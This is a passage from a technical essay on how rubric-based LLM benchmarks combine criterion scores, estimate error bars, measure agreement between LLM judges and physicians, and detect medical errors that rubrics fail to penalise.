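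The difference can reverse a ranking, as two invented models show:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Mean, clipped at the end | Mean, each answer clipped first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model T | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Model U | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Clipping each answer's score at 0 gives Model T's harmful reply the same score as a blank one. Clipping only the final average preserves that difference, but it gives every model with a negative average the same score. It can also hide a faulty rubric. Dhole and Agichtein got an average of −0.04 from model-written rubrics, some of which penalised good behaviour, and clipping would have changed that average to an unremarkable 0.

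*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prevents negative scores by giving credit for every fault an answer avoids and adding the penalty points to the denominator. The harmful answer about labour then scores (10 + 20)/125 = 0.24, but a blank page scores 50/125 = 0.40, which looks like the score of a mediocre answer. This rescaling never changes which answer to a single question ranks higher, but it shrinks the differences between answers more on questions with many penalties.

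HealthBench's formula also fails if a rubric contains only penalties, because the denominator is then 0. In that case, Rao and Callison-Burch's software starts the answer's score at 1 and subtracts the share of the penalty points that the answer incurs.

### Where the weights come from

*LifeSearch*, a benchmark from October 2026, has 203 tasks with about 20 criteria each. Annotators gave each of the 4,014 criteria a weight from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. As with Jafari and colleagues' weighted recall, a task's score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all its criteria. Annotators also marked criteria as "must have" or "nice to have", but the formula ignores these labels, so missing a "must have" lowers the score without triggering a gate. The best of the 12 models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 63.4%.

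People ranked reports from seven models on 30 of the tasks. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with the benchmark's, and the top four models were in the same order. This supports the total score but not the particular weights, since equal weights might have produced the same order.

If a rubric pools its criteria without explicit weights, each category's weight depends on how many criteria it has. Pooling the moon rubric's four constraints, eight facts and one coherence rating would make the facts 8/13 of the score, or 62%, only because the answer key has eight cells. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests models on building financial spreadsheets, prevents this by fixing the weight of each category. Splitting a category into more criteria then divides its weight among them but doesn't increase it. If a criterion doesn't apply to a task, its weight goes to the others in its category. GAMUT's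 fixed weights for its three tiers serve the same purpose.

### How far rankings move

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which equal weights fail. One answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France. Another names the wrong city but scores higher because it has a heading and a friendly closing, and these minor criteria together outweigh correctness.

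To fix this, they have a language model compare the criteria two at a time. The model is given each pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if it holds both times. Suppose the model rates facts above constraints, constraints above coherence, and facts above coherence. If each preference means that one criterion should weigh twice as much as the other, no set of weights fits, because the first two comparisons make facts weigh four times as much as coherence and the third makes them weigh twice as much. The method compromises by taking the weights from the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios, which here gives 0.49 for facts, 0.31 for constraints and 0.20 for coherence. Answer A still wins, by 0.80 to 0.66.

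Yang and colleagues tested the method on six collections of answer pairs, keeping the judge's verdicts fixed and changing only the weights. On RubricBench, scoring with equal weights picked the preferred answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 77.8% for weights that a model assigned directly and 79.5% for weights from comparisons. Across the six collections, weights from comparisons beat equal weights by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, while directly assigned weights did slightly worse than equal weights on two. The gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose two of the method's settings separately for each collection.

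Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) found even less to gain in *From Structure to Validity*. They started with criteria weighted by importance scores of 1 to 5, then tried other ways of combining the same criteria, including one that gives overlapping criteria less weight. Accuracy changed by −1.7 to +0.3 points. The two studies are compatible because Qian and colleagues' baseline already weighted criteria unequally. Weighting criteria by importance helps a little, and refining the weighting further seems to add almost nothing.

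Weights also matter less when the scores rise and fall together. Asthana and colleagues tried four other weightings, including one that gave the ratings 75% of the weight instead of 50%. No model's gated score changed by more than 1.5 points, and the models' ranking never changed. This is unsurprising, because the share of checks passed and the average rating had a correlation of 0.80. Weights matter more for the moon answers, because the one with the better facts has the worse constraint score.

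Changing the weights is most likely to reorder models whose scores are close. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) rescored Korean essays by students and four language models. The original rubric gives 40 points for content, 10 for organization and 50 for expression. Weighting the three equally changed the groups' average scores by up to 5.9 points. In this and several other checks, no model moved from above the students to below them or the reverse, but the order among the models varied. Publishing the verdict on each criterion lets readers test a close result with their own weights.

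### Averaging over questions

A benchmark also has to combine the scores from many questions. Pooling all the criteria, as InFoBench does, can reverse the ranking that comes from scoring each question first and averaging the results. Another pair of invented models shows this:

| | Question with 10 criteria | Question with 40 criteria | Pooled | Averaged by question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model V | 9 met | 20 met | 0.58 | 0.70 |
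| Model W | 5 met | 28 met | 0.66 | 0.60 |

Model W wins the pooled comparison only because the second question has four times as many criteria. HealthBench, LifeSearch and *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) average by question instead. The last of these has 100 tasks with 16 to 77 criteria each, so pooling the criteria would make the longest rubric count almost five times as much as the shortest.

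Averaging by question is usually the better default, because a rubric's length mostly reflects how finely its author split the requirements. Pooling makes sense if the criteria are similar in size and a longer rubric means more work, as with forms in which each field is one criterion.

### Why error bars should count questions

The same choice affects how precise a result looks. The criteria for one answer aren't independent, so a benchmark with 4,014 criteria has fewer than 4,014 independent measurements. For example, an answer that stops after Ganymede misses both of Callisto's figures, and a refusal fails nearly every criterion.

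*GYROval* (2026) gives a standard formula for the effect, where n is the average number of criteria per answer and ρ (rho) is the correlation between criteria of the same answer:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Dividing the number of criteria by the design effect gives the number of independent criteria that would be equally informative. With LifeSearch's 19.8 criteria per task and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 4.8, so the 4,014 criteria are as informative as about 840 independent ones. Ignoring the weights, the 95% margin of error around GPT-5.6 Sol's score is about 3.3 points, compared with 1.5 if every criterion were independent.

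The evaluator doesn't need to know ρ. The simple solution is to compute one score per question and treat the questions as the measurements:

standard error = standard deviation of the question scores / √(number of questions)

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how much this kind of dependence can affect the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error was 1.34 points when Miller allowed for the shared passages and 0.44 when he didn't. If questions in a rubric benchmark share a source document, the evaluator should group them by document when calculating the standard error.

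LifeSearch reports GPT-5.6 Sol's score as 63.44 ± 0.27, where 0.27 is the standard deviation over three runs on the same tasks. This measures how much the model's results vary from run to run, but not how much the score might change with 203 different tasks.

Miller also recommends comparing two models by the difference in their scores on each question, which removes much of the noise caused by differences in question difficulty. Rao and Callison-Burch did this for 65 research questions with 931 criteria. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Gemini's research tool scored 0.69 and OpenAI's scored 0.62, with overlapping 95% intervals. A test on the question-by-question differences still found strong evidence of a gap (p = 0.003). With another judge, the test found little evidence of one (p = 0.22). Error bars computed from one judge's verdicts can't show how much a result depends on the choice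 of judge.

With few questions, even these error bars can be too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual formulas when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. For grouped data, it recommends a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly.

### Learning the combination from people

An evaluator can estimate the weights from human ratings instead of choosing them. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) had a language model answer nine questions about each conversation with an AI system, covering qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and citation quality. For each question, the model gave a probability for every possible answer. A small neural network then combined these probabilities to predict how satisfied a human judge would be, on a scale of 1 to 4. Part of the network was specific to each judge, so it could learn that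 one person cares more about citations than another. The network's typical error was under half a point, about half that of the uncalibrated baseline.

A later paper, *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, also fits its final step to human scores. It keeps the LLM judge fixed and trains a calibration function on labelled examples to convert the judge's structured results into a score on the human scale. It then tests the function on separate examples, which matters because a flexible function can fit quirks of its training examples.

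Simple regression can also uncover weights that people used but never wrote down. Rao and Callison-Burch had teaching assistants' total marks and criterion-by-criterion verdicts for chemistry answers, but not the weights. For three of the four exam questions, the weights they estimated explained at least 98.5% of the variation in the marks and were close to whole numbers.

That worked because the assistants had apparently used a fixed marking scheme. Raters judging overall satisfaction have no such scheme, and a learned combination can only reproduce what they noticed. If they didn't check Europa's diameter, a wrong diameter will hardly affect the combined score. Jahan and colleagues' regression also gave relevance a negative weight, which shows that a combination can predict preferences without having sensible weights.

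### Ranking without weights

Pareto dominance compares answers without using weights. One answer dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Suppose Answer C scores (0.75, 0.63, 0.50). Answer A, at (0.75, 0.75, 1.00), dominates it, so A ranks higher with any positive weights. But neither A nor B dominates the other, so this method leaves them unranked.

The method uses only the order of the levels, so it works with coherence ratings without assuming anything about the distances between them. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, recommend it for leaderboards. All the systems that no other system dominates share first place. The evaluator then removes them and gives second place to every system that no other remaining system dominates, and so on.

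Ranking by dominance produces many ties. If two models' scores were independent and never equal, one model would dominate the other a quarter of the time with three scores, and once in 32 times with six. Real scores tend to rise together, which reduces ties, but *E Pluribus Unum* (2023) warns that the group of undominated models grows quickly as evaluators add scores.

Schuff and colleagues ranked 15 question-answering systems by several human ratings, and eight tied for first. One of the eight was an artificial system that gave random answers alongside the correct supporting facts. Under dominance, a single strong score is enough to keep a system in first place, however badly it does on the other scores. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) had a more useful result when it compared language models on code, mathematics and instruction following. Only three models were undominated, few enough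 for a user to choose among them by looking at the three scores.

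## How far graders agree, and whether rewording the rubric helps

Every formula for combining scores depends on graders' verdicts, and even experts often disagree about those. To test HealthBench's grading, OpenAI had 186 physicians judge answers against 34 of the benchmark's general criteria. Nearly every case, meaning one answer paired with one criterion, had two graders. The physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases and disagreed on 22.5% of the cases (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*).

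The graders marked criteria "met" 77% of the time. Two graders who gave random verdicts in that proportion would disagree on 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is only about 0.36.

### What makes physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas counted "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, then modelled each verdict as a sum:

verdict = overall average + physician's leniency + criterion's easiness + remainder

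The model estimates how much each part varies:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The square root of each variance gives the typical size of the effect. The share of cases a physician passes typically differs from the average by about 7 percentage points, and the pass rate for a criterion typically differs from the average by about 17 points.

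Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remainder to physicians judging particular cases differently or inconsistently. But the remainder also includes real differences between answers, because their model has no term for the case. If both physicians pass one answer and both fail another, they agree completely, but the difference between the two answers' verdicts still adds to the remainder.

The split rate roughly shows how large each part is. Two verdicts on the same case have a variance of 0.5 if they differ and 0 if they match. About 22% of pairs differ, so the average variance within a pair is 0.11, or 61% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4% for leniency leaves about 59 percentage points for disagreement over particular cases. The other 23 points of the remainder come from differences both physicians noticed between answers.

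Disagreement is still the largest part, and it is hard to predict. The criterion physicians were applying explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether they disagreed. Excluding seven unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 points. Because all 34 criteria are general, the study can't show whether criteria written for a single question would lead to less disagreement.

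Graders disagreed more often when information was missing. Physicians had separately labelled the kind of uncertainty in the conversation for 8,526 cases. Graders split on 28.0% of cases where the user had left out relevant details or phrased something ambiguously, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of those where the medical evidence itself was unsettled.

A likely reason is that physicians can agree the evidence is unsettled and then check whether the answer includes that caveat. If a parent asks about a feverish child without giving an age, each physician has to imagine one, and advice that suits a ten-year-old could be dangerous for a newborn. But the comparison didn't control for the criteria, which may differ between the groups, and the labels explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Adding the missing details to the questions would probably remove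 some of the disagreement, but most of it would remain.

Two graders per case are enough to estimate the overall rate of disagreement across thousands of cases, but they provide much less information about a single case. If 80% of all physicians would pass an answer, two chosen at random will disagree 32% of the time, and if physicians are evenly divided, two will agree half the time. When two graders disagree, there is also no majority. Since no physician graded the same case twice, the data can't separate differences between physicians' standards from inconsistency in each physician's own grading, which may be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-read biopsies with borderline cell changes repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

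### Judges compared with people

Researchers often accept an LLM judge if it agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. Two more medical benchmarks allow this comparison. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and their criteria to Japanese healthcare. *ClinConsensus* had two groups of physicians grade the same 82,500 pairs of answers and criteria. All the figures below are macro F1:

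| Benchmark | Between physicians | Between LLM judges and physicians |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme | 0.71 (GPT-4.1) |
| Hisada and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.80 to 0.85 (nine set-ups) |
| *ClinConsensus* | 0.77 | 0.76 (GPT-5.1), 0.83 (a small model trained on physicians' verdicts) |

GPT-4.1 agrees with HealthBench's physicians about as well as they agree with one another. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that its macro F1 of 0.71 mainly reflects disagreement among the physicians, which limits how well any grader can do. That seems to be only part of the explanation. Two physicians both give a "met" verdict in about 66 of every 100 cases, both give "not met" in 12, and disagree in 22. Comparing one physician with the other gives a macro F1 of about 0.68, but a judge that matched every unanimous verdict would score at least 0.80, however it handled the cases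 where they disagreed.

In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five newer models vote on a sample of HealthBench cases, excluding those on which the physicians tied. The majority vote still reached only 0.68. The judges used low reasoning settings, which may have lowered the score, but physician ties can't explain it.

In the Japanese study, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.51. A review group that included physicians settled the disagreements. All nine judge set-ups had a higher macro F1 against the final labels than the two physicians had against each other. This comparison favours the judges, because when two physicians disagree, one of them must match the final label. If the review kept every verdict they agreed on, the average physician matched about 88% of the final labels (100 − 24.4/2). The best judge, a Qwen model with 27 billion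 parameters, matched about 85%. This second comparison gives no reason to think that the judges were better than a physician, although it favours the physicians because their own verdicts helped determine the labels.

Agreement on single criteria doesn't guarantee accurate scores for whole conversations either. GPT-6.1-Sol had a macro F1 of 0.795, but its conversation scores were off by 0.26 on average. The two physicians' scores differed by 0.24.

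Agreement also depends on which model wrote the answers. In *ClinConsensus*, the two groups' agreement, measured by macro F1, was 0.84 for answers by DeepSeek V3.2 but 0.71 for those by Kimi K2.5. When agreement was low, the answer was often plausible but only implied something the criterion required, such as when to seek emergency care.

GPT-5.1 was also much stricter than the physicians, passing 36.9% of the criteria while the two physician groups passed 51.0% and 54.3%. A macro F1 of 0.76 does not show this difference. Four of the top five models stayed in the top five when the trained judge replaced GPT-5.1, so strictness affected the scores more than the ranking.

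The trained judge agreed with each group of physicians better than the groups agreed with each other, probably because it learned the typical verdict without any one physician's quirks. That makes it a good predictor of physicians' decisions, but it will also have learned to miss any problem that physicians tend to miss.

### Agreeing and being right

A faulty criterion can lead every grader to the same wrong verdict. For a conversation about chest pain from Brazil, one HealthBench criterion requires the answer to give Brazilian emergency numbers. Hisada and colleagues first translated this criterion into Japanese without adapting it for Japan. None of 54 answers met it, although 48 correctly gave 119, Japan's number for an ambulance. After physicians adapted the rubric, those 48 answers met the criterion, and the total score of one answer by Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 0.51 to 0.84.

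Judges can also make the same mistake, which a measure of agreement between them would count as a success. In a trial by Han and Kim, a HealthBench criterion required that the answer not ask the user for more information. The test answer consisted only of questions, yet Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both marked the criterion "met". Haiku correctly explained that the answer failed, but its final verdict was still "met". Luna gave no explanation.

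*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges give the right verdict on a single criterion. Four models first graded real answers against 20,685 criteria for following instructions. The benchmark excludes every verdict on which all four agreed. The models then judged the disputed criteria one at a time, with reasons, and the 2,034 verdicts on which they now agreed became the "easy" set. For the rest, two stronger models read the arguments, and the 1,452 verdicts on which those two agreed became the "hard" set.

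Pan and colleagues measure balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on met and on unmet criteria, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o scored 84% on the easy set but 56% on the hard one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored 56% on the hard set, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 83%. OpenAI's o3 did best there, with 85%, but it was one of the two models that had set the labels for the hard set. People who checked 160 of the labels agreed with 85% of them, so small differences between the best judges may mean little. Accuracy on ordinary criteria should be higher, since even the easy set contains only criteria that judges had disputed.

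The type of criterion also mattered. For criteria about order, such as a requirement to describe Jupiter's moons from the innermost outward, GPT-4o was right on 61% across both sets and the open model gpt-oss-120b on 95%.

Judging one criterion per request worked better than judging the whole list at once. When the judges also gave reasons, judging criteria separately raised GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy from 70% to 82% and an older Qwen model's from 70% to 77%. However, the test was biased toward this result, because its criteria were ones that judges had disputed when grading whole lists, and its easy labels came from judging one criterion at a time.

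A comparison that doesn't use those labels is more convincing. Three judges graded the same answers by a small Qwen model. When they graded whole lists of criteria at once without giving reasons, GPT-5.1 found that the answers met 55% of the criteria and GPT-4o found 80%. When they graded one criterion at a time and gave reasons, the results ranged from 62% to 74%, so choosing a different judge could still change the score by 12 points.

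Whether reasoning helps by itself is less clear. Asking for reasons improved accuracy by 7 to 9 points in Pan and colleagues' test, but the Qwen judge in the Japanese study did slightly better with its reasoning mode off (0.85) than on (0.82 to 0.83).

### How judge errors distort scores

Random mistakes by a judge don't simply cancel out. Suppose a judge passes 90% of the criteria that an answer meets and 30% of those it doesn't. One model truly meets 80% of its criteria, and another meets 60%. The judge reports:

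0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.78

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.66

The 20-point gap has shrunk to 12. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge with the same error rates. That judge overstates any true rate below 75% and understates any above it.

The calculation also works in reverse. If p is the share of criteria the judge passes, s its pass rate on met criteria and f its pass rate on unmet ones, then

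true share = (p − f) / (s − f)

For the two models, this gives (0.78 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.80 and (0.66 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.60. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The evaluator estimates s and f by comparing a sample of verdicts with human grades.

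The formula assumes that the judge passes met criteria more often than unmet ones, and that s and f are the same in the sample as in the full evaluation. The share of met criteria may differ between the two, as Lee and colleagues show. The formula also assumes that the human labels are correct. Suppose a judge never errs, but 12% of the human labels are wrong and half of the criteria in the sample are truly met. The judge will then appear to have s = 0.88 and f = 0.12, and the formula will wrongly raise a true score of 80% to 89%.

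The correction also adds uncertainty. Suppose people check 100 met and 100 unmet criteria for the judge above. By Lee and colleagues' formula, each corrected rate then has a 95% margin of about 8 points, even if the judge grades unlimited answers. Averaging 200 human verdicts on a random sample, without the judge, would give a margin of 5 to 7 points. For all seven real judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human choices between two answers, human labels alone gave a more precise estimate than the corrected judge.

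The judge is more useful for comparing models. An error in s or f moves both corrected rates in the same direction, so it partly cancels in the difference between them. The 20-point gap therefore has a margin of error of only about 4 points, compared with about 9 for human grading alone with 200 verdicts per model. But this advantage depends on the judge having the same error rates for both models. If it passed 50% of the second model's unmet criteria instead of 30%, perhaps because that model writes more confidently, it would pass 74% of that model's criteria overall. If the formula still used 30%, it would give a corrected rate of 73% instead of the true 60%.

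Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go wrong. Two judges graded biology answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, where the correct answers were known. One judge, Mistral Large, passed Qwen's right answers 38 points more often than its wrong ones, but for Gemma the difference was only 9 points. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. These are the estimates of its lead based on Mistral Large's verdicts:

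| Method | Gemma's lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The correction with shared error rates gave worse results than no correction. PPI++ needs human labels for each model's own answers. In its simplest form, it takes the judge's pass rate on all of a model's answers, then adds the human pass rate minus the judge's pass rate on the labelled ones. If the judge passes 66% overall, and in the labelled sample people pass 58% and the judge 65%, the estimate is 59%. PPI++ also adjusts how much it relies on the judge. It was the only method in the table that put Gemma ahead, but it overstated the lead.

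The safest approach is to have people grade some answers from every model being compared. If the judge's error rates clearly differ between models, no formula for correcting the scores will make a close ranking trustworthy.

### Which edits bring judges closer to people

A clearer rubric might reduce judge errors. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. They had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B grade student essays from three writing tasks and answers from Qin and colleagues' instruction-following benchmark. People had graded with the original rubrics, and only the models received edited ones. Huynh and colleagues measured agreement on a scale from −1 to 1, based on how consistently a model and people ranked pairs of texts.

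The essay rubrics had 13 separate criteria across the three tasks, such as organization and word choice. The table counts only differences that were statistically significant:

| Edit | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Essays: judge one criterion per request | Better on 6 of 13 criteria, worse on 4 | Better on 11 of 13 |
| Essays: also add context and three graded examples | Better on all 13 | Better on 2, worse on 3 |
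| Essays, overall mark: cut the 10 to 18 examples to three | Better on 1 of 3 tasks, worse on 2 | Better on 1 of 3 |
| Instructions: judge one question per request | 0.17 to 0.46 | 0.17 to 0.45 |
| Instructions: also add three graded examples | No clear change | No clear change |

Judging one question at a time had by far the largest effect on the instruction-following answers. When the models received all the questions together, they had a strong tendency to answer "yes".

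Examples helped GPT-4o with essays but not with instructions. This is likely because the example essays answered the same writing task under the same criteria, while the example instructions came with different questions from the ones the model had to answer. The original examples for two of the essay tasks also included explanations of their marks, and those were the two tasks on which GPT-4o did worse with fewer examples.

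Splitting the judgment into parts didn't always help. On the instruction-following answers, GPT-4o's overall marks agreed with people's at 0.54, while its yes-or-no answers, judged one at a time, agreed with people's at 0.46. The gap is hard to interpret because the two figures compare different human scores, but it is a reason to test a detailed rubric against a simple one before adopting the detailed one. Both models are old by late-2026 standards, and they often responded differently to the same edit, so a designer would need to repeat the test with the judge they plan to use.

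### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

Human labels are expensive, so it would be convenient to find and fix unclear wording with judges alone. Han and Kim tested such a method in October 2026, with three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as judges. An editor model split each rubric into short clauses, and the judges applied every clause to a development sample. The editor then used the disputed texts and the judges' reasons to rewrite the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, up to half of them. Where possible, it added examples on which all five judges had agreed.

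As a control, the editor also rewrote the same number of clauses chosen at random from the rest, because almost any rewriting with examples might raise agreement, whether or not it targets the disputed clauses. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and statistical tests in advance, and the study took 129,770 requests to the judges.

The table shows the change from the original rubric to the one with rewritten disputed clauses. Agreement among judges is Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement with people is a rank correlation for SummEval and the chatbot replies, and macro F1 for HealthBench:

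| Collection | Agreement among judges | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news summaries) | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| USR (chatbot replies) | +0.027 | +0.005 |

Only the 0.069 rise in alpha on SummEval, from 0.577 to 0.646, was statistically significant after Han and Kim corrected for running nine tests. Rewriting the randomly chosen clauses instead left alpha at 0.572. Disagreement among judges was therefore a good guide to where they read the rubric differently. But the judges' agreement with the human experts didn't detectably improve, though a small gain is possible (95% interval for the change: −0.037 to 0.021).

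The method cannot determine which meaning people intended for a clause. Suppose five judges disagree about whether an answer on Jupiter's moons "suits a twelve-year-old" because some object to the unexplained term "orbital period". The editor might rewrite the criterion as "Explains every technical term". All five could then agree, even if the teacher who wrote the question was mainly worried about long sentences.

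The random edits led to slightly better agreement with people than the targeted edits on all three collections, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The HealthBench result is weak evidence either way, because the method changed only five of the 34 criteria, and those five covered 15% of the cases. Three of the five judges came from the same company as the editor, so its wording may have raised their agreement more than it would for other judges.

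GPT-4o's essay grading improved in Huynh and colleagues' study, while Han and Kim's method brought no clear gain, perhaps because their examples came from different sources. People had marked Huynh and colleagues' example essays, so the model could see what people meant by a good essay, whereas Han and Kim's examples showed only what the judges already agreed on. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, too, short examples helped a little, while expansions written by a model did harm. Han and Kim sensibly suggest using judges' disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using a few human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

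### What to report about the graders

Fiedler recommends stating whether the scores are raw or corrected, which answers people labelled for the correction, and which kinds of uncertainty the error bars include. For a rubric, readers also need to know:

- the judge's version, settings and full prompt, including whether it graded one criterion at a time
- how many people graded each answer, how often they agreed, and who settled their disagreements
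- how well the judge agreed with people on the same answers, by the same measure
- the judge's pass rates on met and unmet criteria, separately for each model in the comparison
- how often the judge changes its verdict when it grades the same answer again

The last figure can be surprisingly high. In the Japanese study, the main judge changed 7.3% of its verdicts when it graded the same answers again with identical criteria. When Han and Kim repeated their SummEval ratings, GPT-6 Luna gave a different score in 25% of comparisons between runs. If ratings are on a scale, the report should also give the scale's range, because the study of grading scales found that changing the range alone could change a judge's scores.

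Judges from one company shouldn't count as fully independent graders. On SummEval, the average weighted kappa was 0.71 among the three Claude models and 0.58 among three small models from different companies. The groups also differed in model size, so sharing a company may not fully explain the higher agreement.

Error bars for agreement, like those for scores, should treat answers rather than criteria as the independent samples. *LiveMedBench* had two physicians check its grader on 292 criteria from 50 cases. If the grader matched the physicians on 80% of the criteria, a correlation of 0.2 between criteria from the same case would widen the margin of error from 4.6 points to 6.4. A check of that size can identify a very poor grader but can't show which of two similar graders is better.

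## Errors that leave the score unchanged

Suppose Answer B, which gives the diameters of Jupiter's four moons correctly, ends with one more sentence: "Unlike Saturn, Jupiter has no rings." This is false, because Jupiter has faint rings of dust. The answer still meets all four constraints if it has at most 150 words. Its fact recall stays at 4/8 because the answer key has no entry about rings, and a closing remark about the planet gives a grader little reason to change the coherence rating. With equal weights, the mean of the three scores is still 0.67. A wrong diameter for Europa would have lowered it to 0.63.

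A rubric can penalize an error only if some criterion covers it. Even a general criterion such as "Makes no false statement about the moons" wouldn't cover an error about the rings. Checking every statement against an outside source could catch such an error, but HealthBench and many other benchmarks don't include that step. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the rubrics of three medical benchmarks miss.

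### Planting one error per answer

The team, at the University of Oxford, listed 13 types of error that earlier studies had found in medical answers by language models, and revised the list with clinicians:

| Error | What the altered answer does |
|---|---|
| Missed contraindication | Recommends a treatment that is unsafe for this patient |
| Wrong diagnosis | Names the wrong condition |
| Additional diagnosis | Adds a condition that nobody has tested for |
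| Treatment error | Presents a treatment that contradicts the evidence as established practice |
| Dosage error | Gives the right drug in the wrong dose or on the wrong schedule |
| Threshold error | Gives the wrong cut-off for taking the right action, such as a wrong blood pressure target |
| Evidence fabrication | Cites an invented study, statistic or guideline |
| Under-triage | Tells a patient who needs care to wait |
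| Over-triage | Sends a patient to urgent care needlessly |
| Omission | Leaves out a critical step or safeguard |
| Failure to seek information | Doesn't ask for details or tests that it needs |
| Overconfidence | States an uncertain conclusion as definite |
| Overgeneralization | Extends a finding about one group to everyone |

OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers. Two models independently decided which types of error would fit each answer, and only types they agreed on were used. A third model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, inserted one error without seeing the rubric and left the rest of the answer unchanged. A program limited the size of the edit, so that a dosage error, for example, could replace at most six tokens (words or parts of words). Finally, an LLM judge checked that the answer still read fluently and that the error was of the intended type and could plausibly change the patient's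 diagnosis or care.

Twelve reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs with the altered text highlighted. Two reviewers judged each pair. They said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management in 80.3% of the reviews, and the two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the pairs. Most disagreements involved four types of error, including evidence fabrication. One altered answer cited an invented study of over 15,000 cases for a correct figure about hair transplants. A physiotherapist thought this wouldn't change the patient's care, while a doctor thought it might make the patient more likely to agree to the operation.

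### How often the score changed

An LLM judge scored the original and altered answers separately, using each benchmark's own rubrics. Farrow and colleagues summarize the results with a paired AUROC, a version of a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups:

paired AUROC = (pairs in which the original scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

It is 1 if the original always scores higher and 0.5 if the scores are no better than a coin toss.

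| Benchmark | Original higher (%) | Tie (%) | Altered answer higher (%) | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1 | 57.7 | 11.2 | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1 | 76.6 | 7.3 | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0 | 89.2 | 3.7 | 0.516 |

Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks. On HealthBench, the original answer scored higher in 31.1% of pairs, which probably overstates how many errors the rubrics caught. The altered answer scored higher in 11.2%, and much of this is likely to be noise, since regrading the same answers on another day changed the result for 13% of pairs. If noise favors the original as often as the altered answer, the rubrics caught about 20% of the errors (31.1 − 11.2). Some altered answers may instead have scored higher because an invented study can satisfy a criterion that requires evidence.

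HealthBench Professional averages only 2.16 criteria per question, compared with 11.45 in the HealthBench sample, which probably explains some of its ties. Within HealthBench, longer rubrics broke more ties, but often in the wrong direction. The original scored higher in 88% of the untied pairs for questions with the fewest criteria (2 to 6), but in only 68% for those with the most (16 to 31). AUROC therefore barely differed between the two groups (0.573 and 0.597).

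Changing the judge helped somewhat. On a set of HealthBench pairs in which another model had inserted errors, AUROC was 0.608 with GPT-4.1 (the benchmark's usual judge), 0.619 with GLM 5.2 and 0.656 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ties were still the most common result with every judge, though only narrowly with GLM.

### Which errors the rubrics caught

The next table gives the HealthBench results by type of error, in percent. It leaves out failure to seek information, which had only six pairs. The last column is the share of altered answers whose rubric had no question-specific criterion about the altered content, according to a vote of three models.

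| Error | Reviews saying it could change care | Original higher | Tie | No relevant criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 100 | 72.8 | 23.6 | 24 |
| Treatment error | 94 | 60.5 | 34.0 | 45 |
| Missed contraindication | 94 | 56.7 | 38.7 | 47 |
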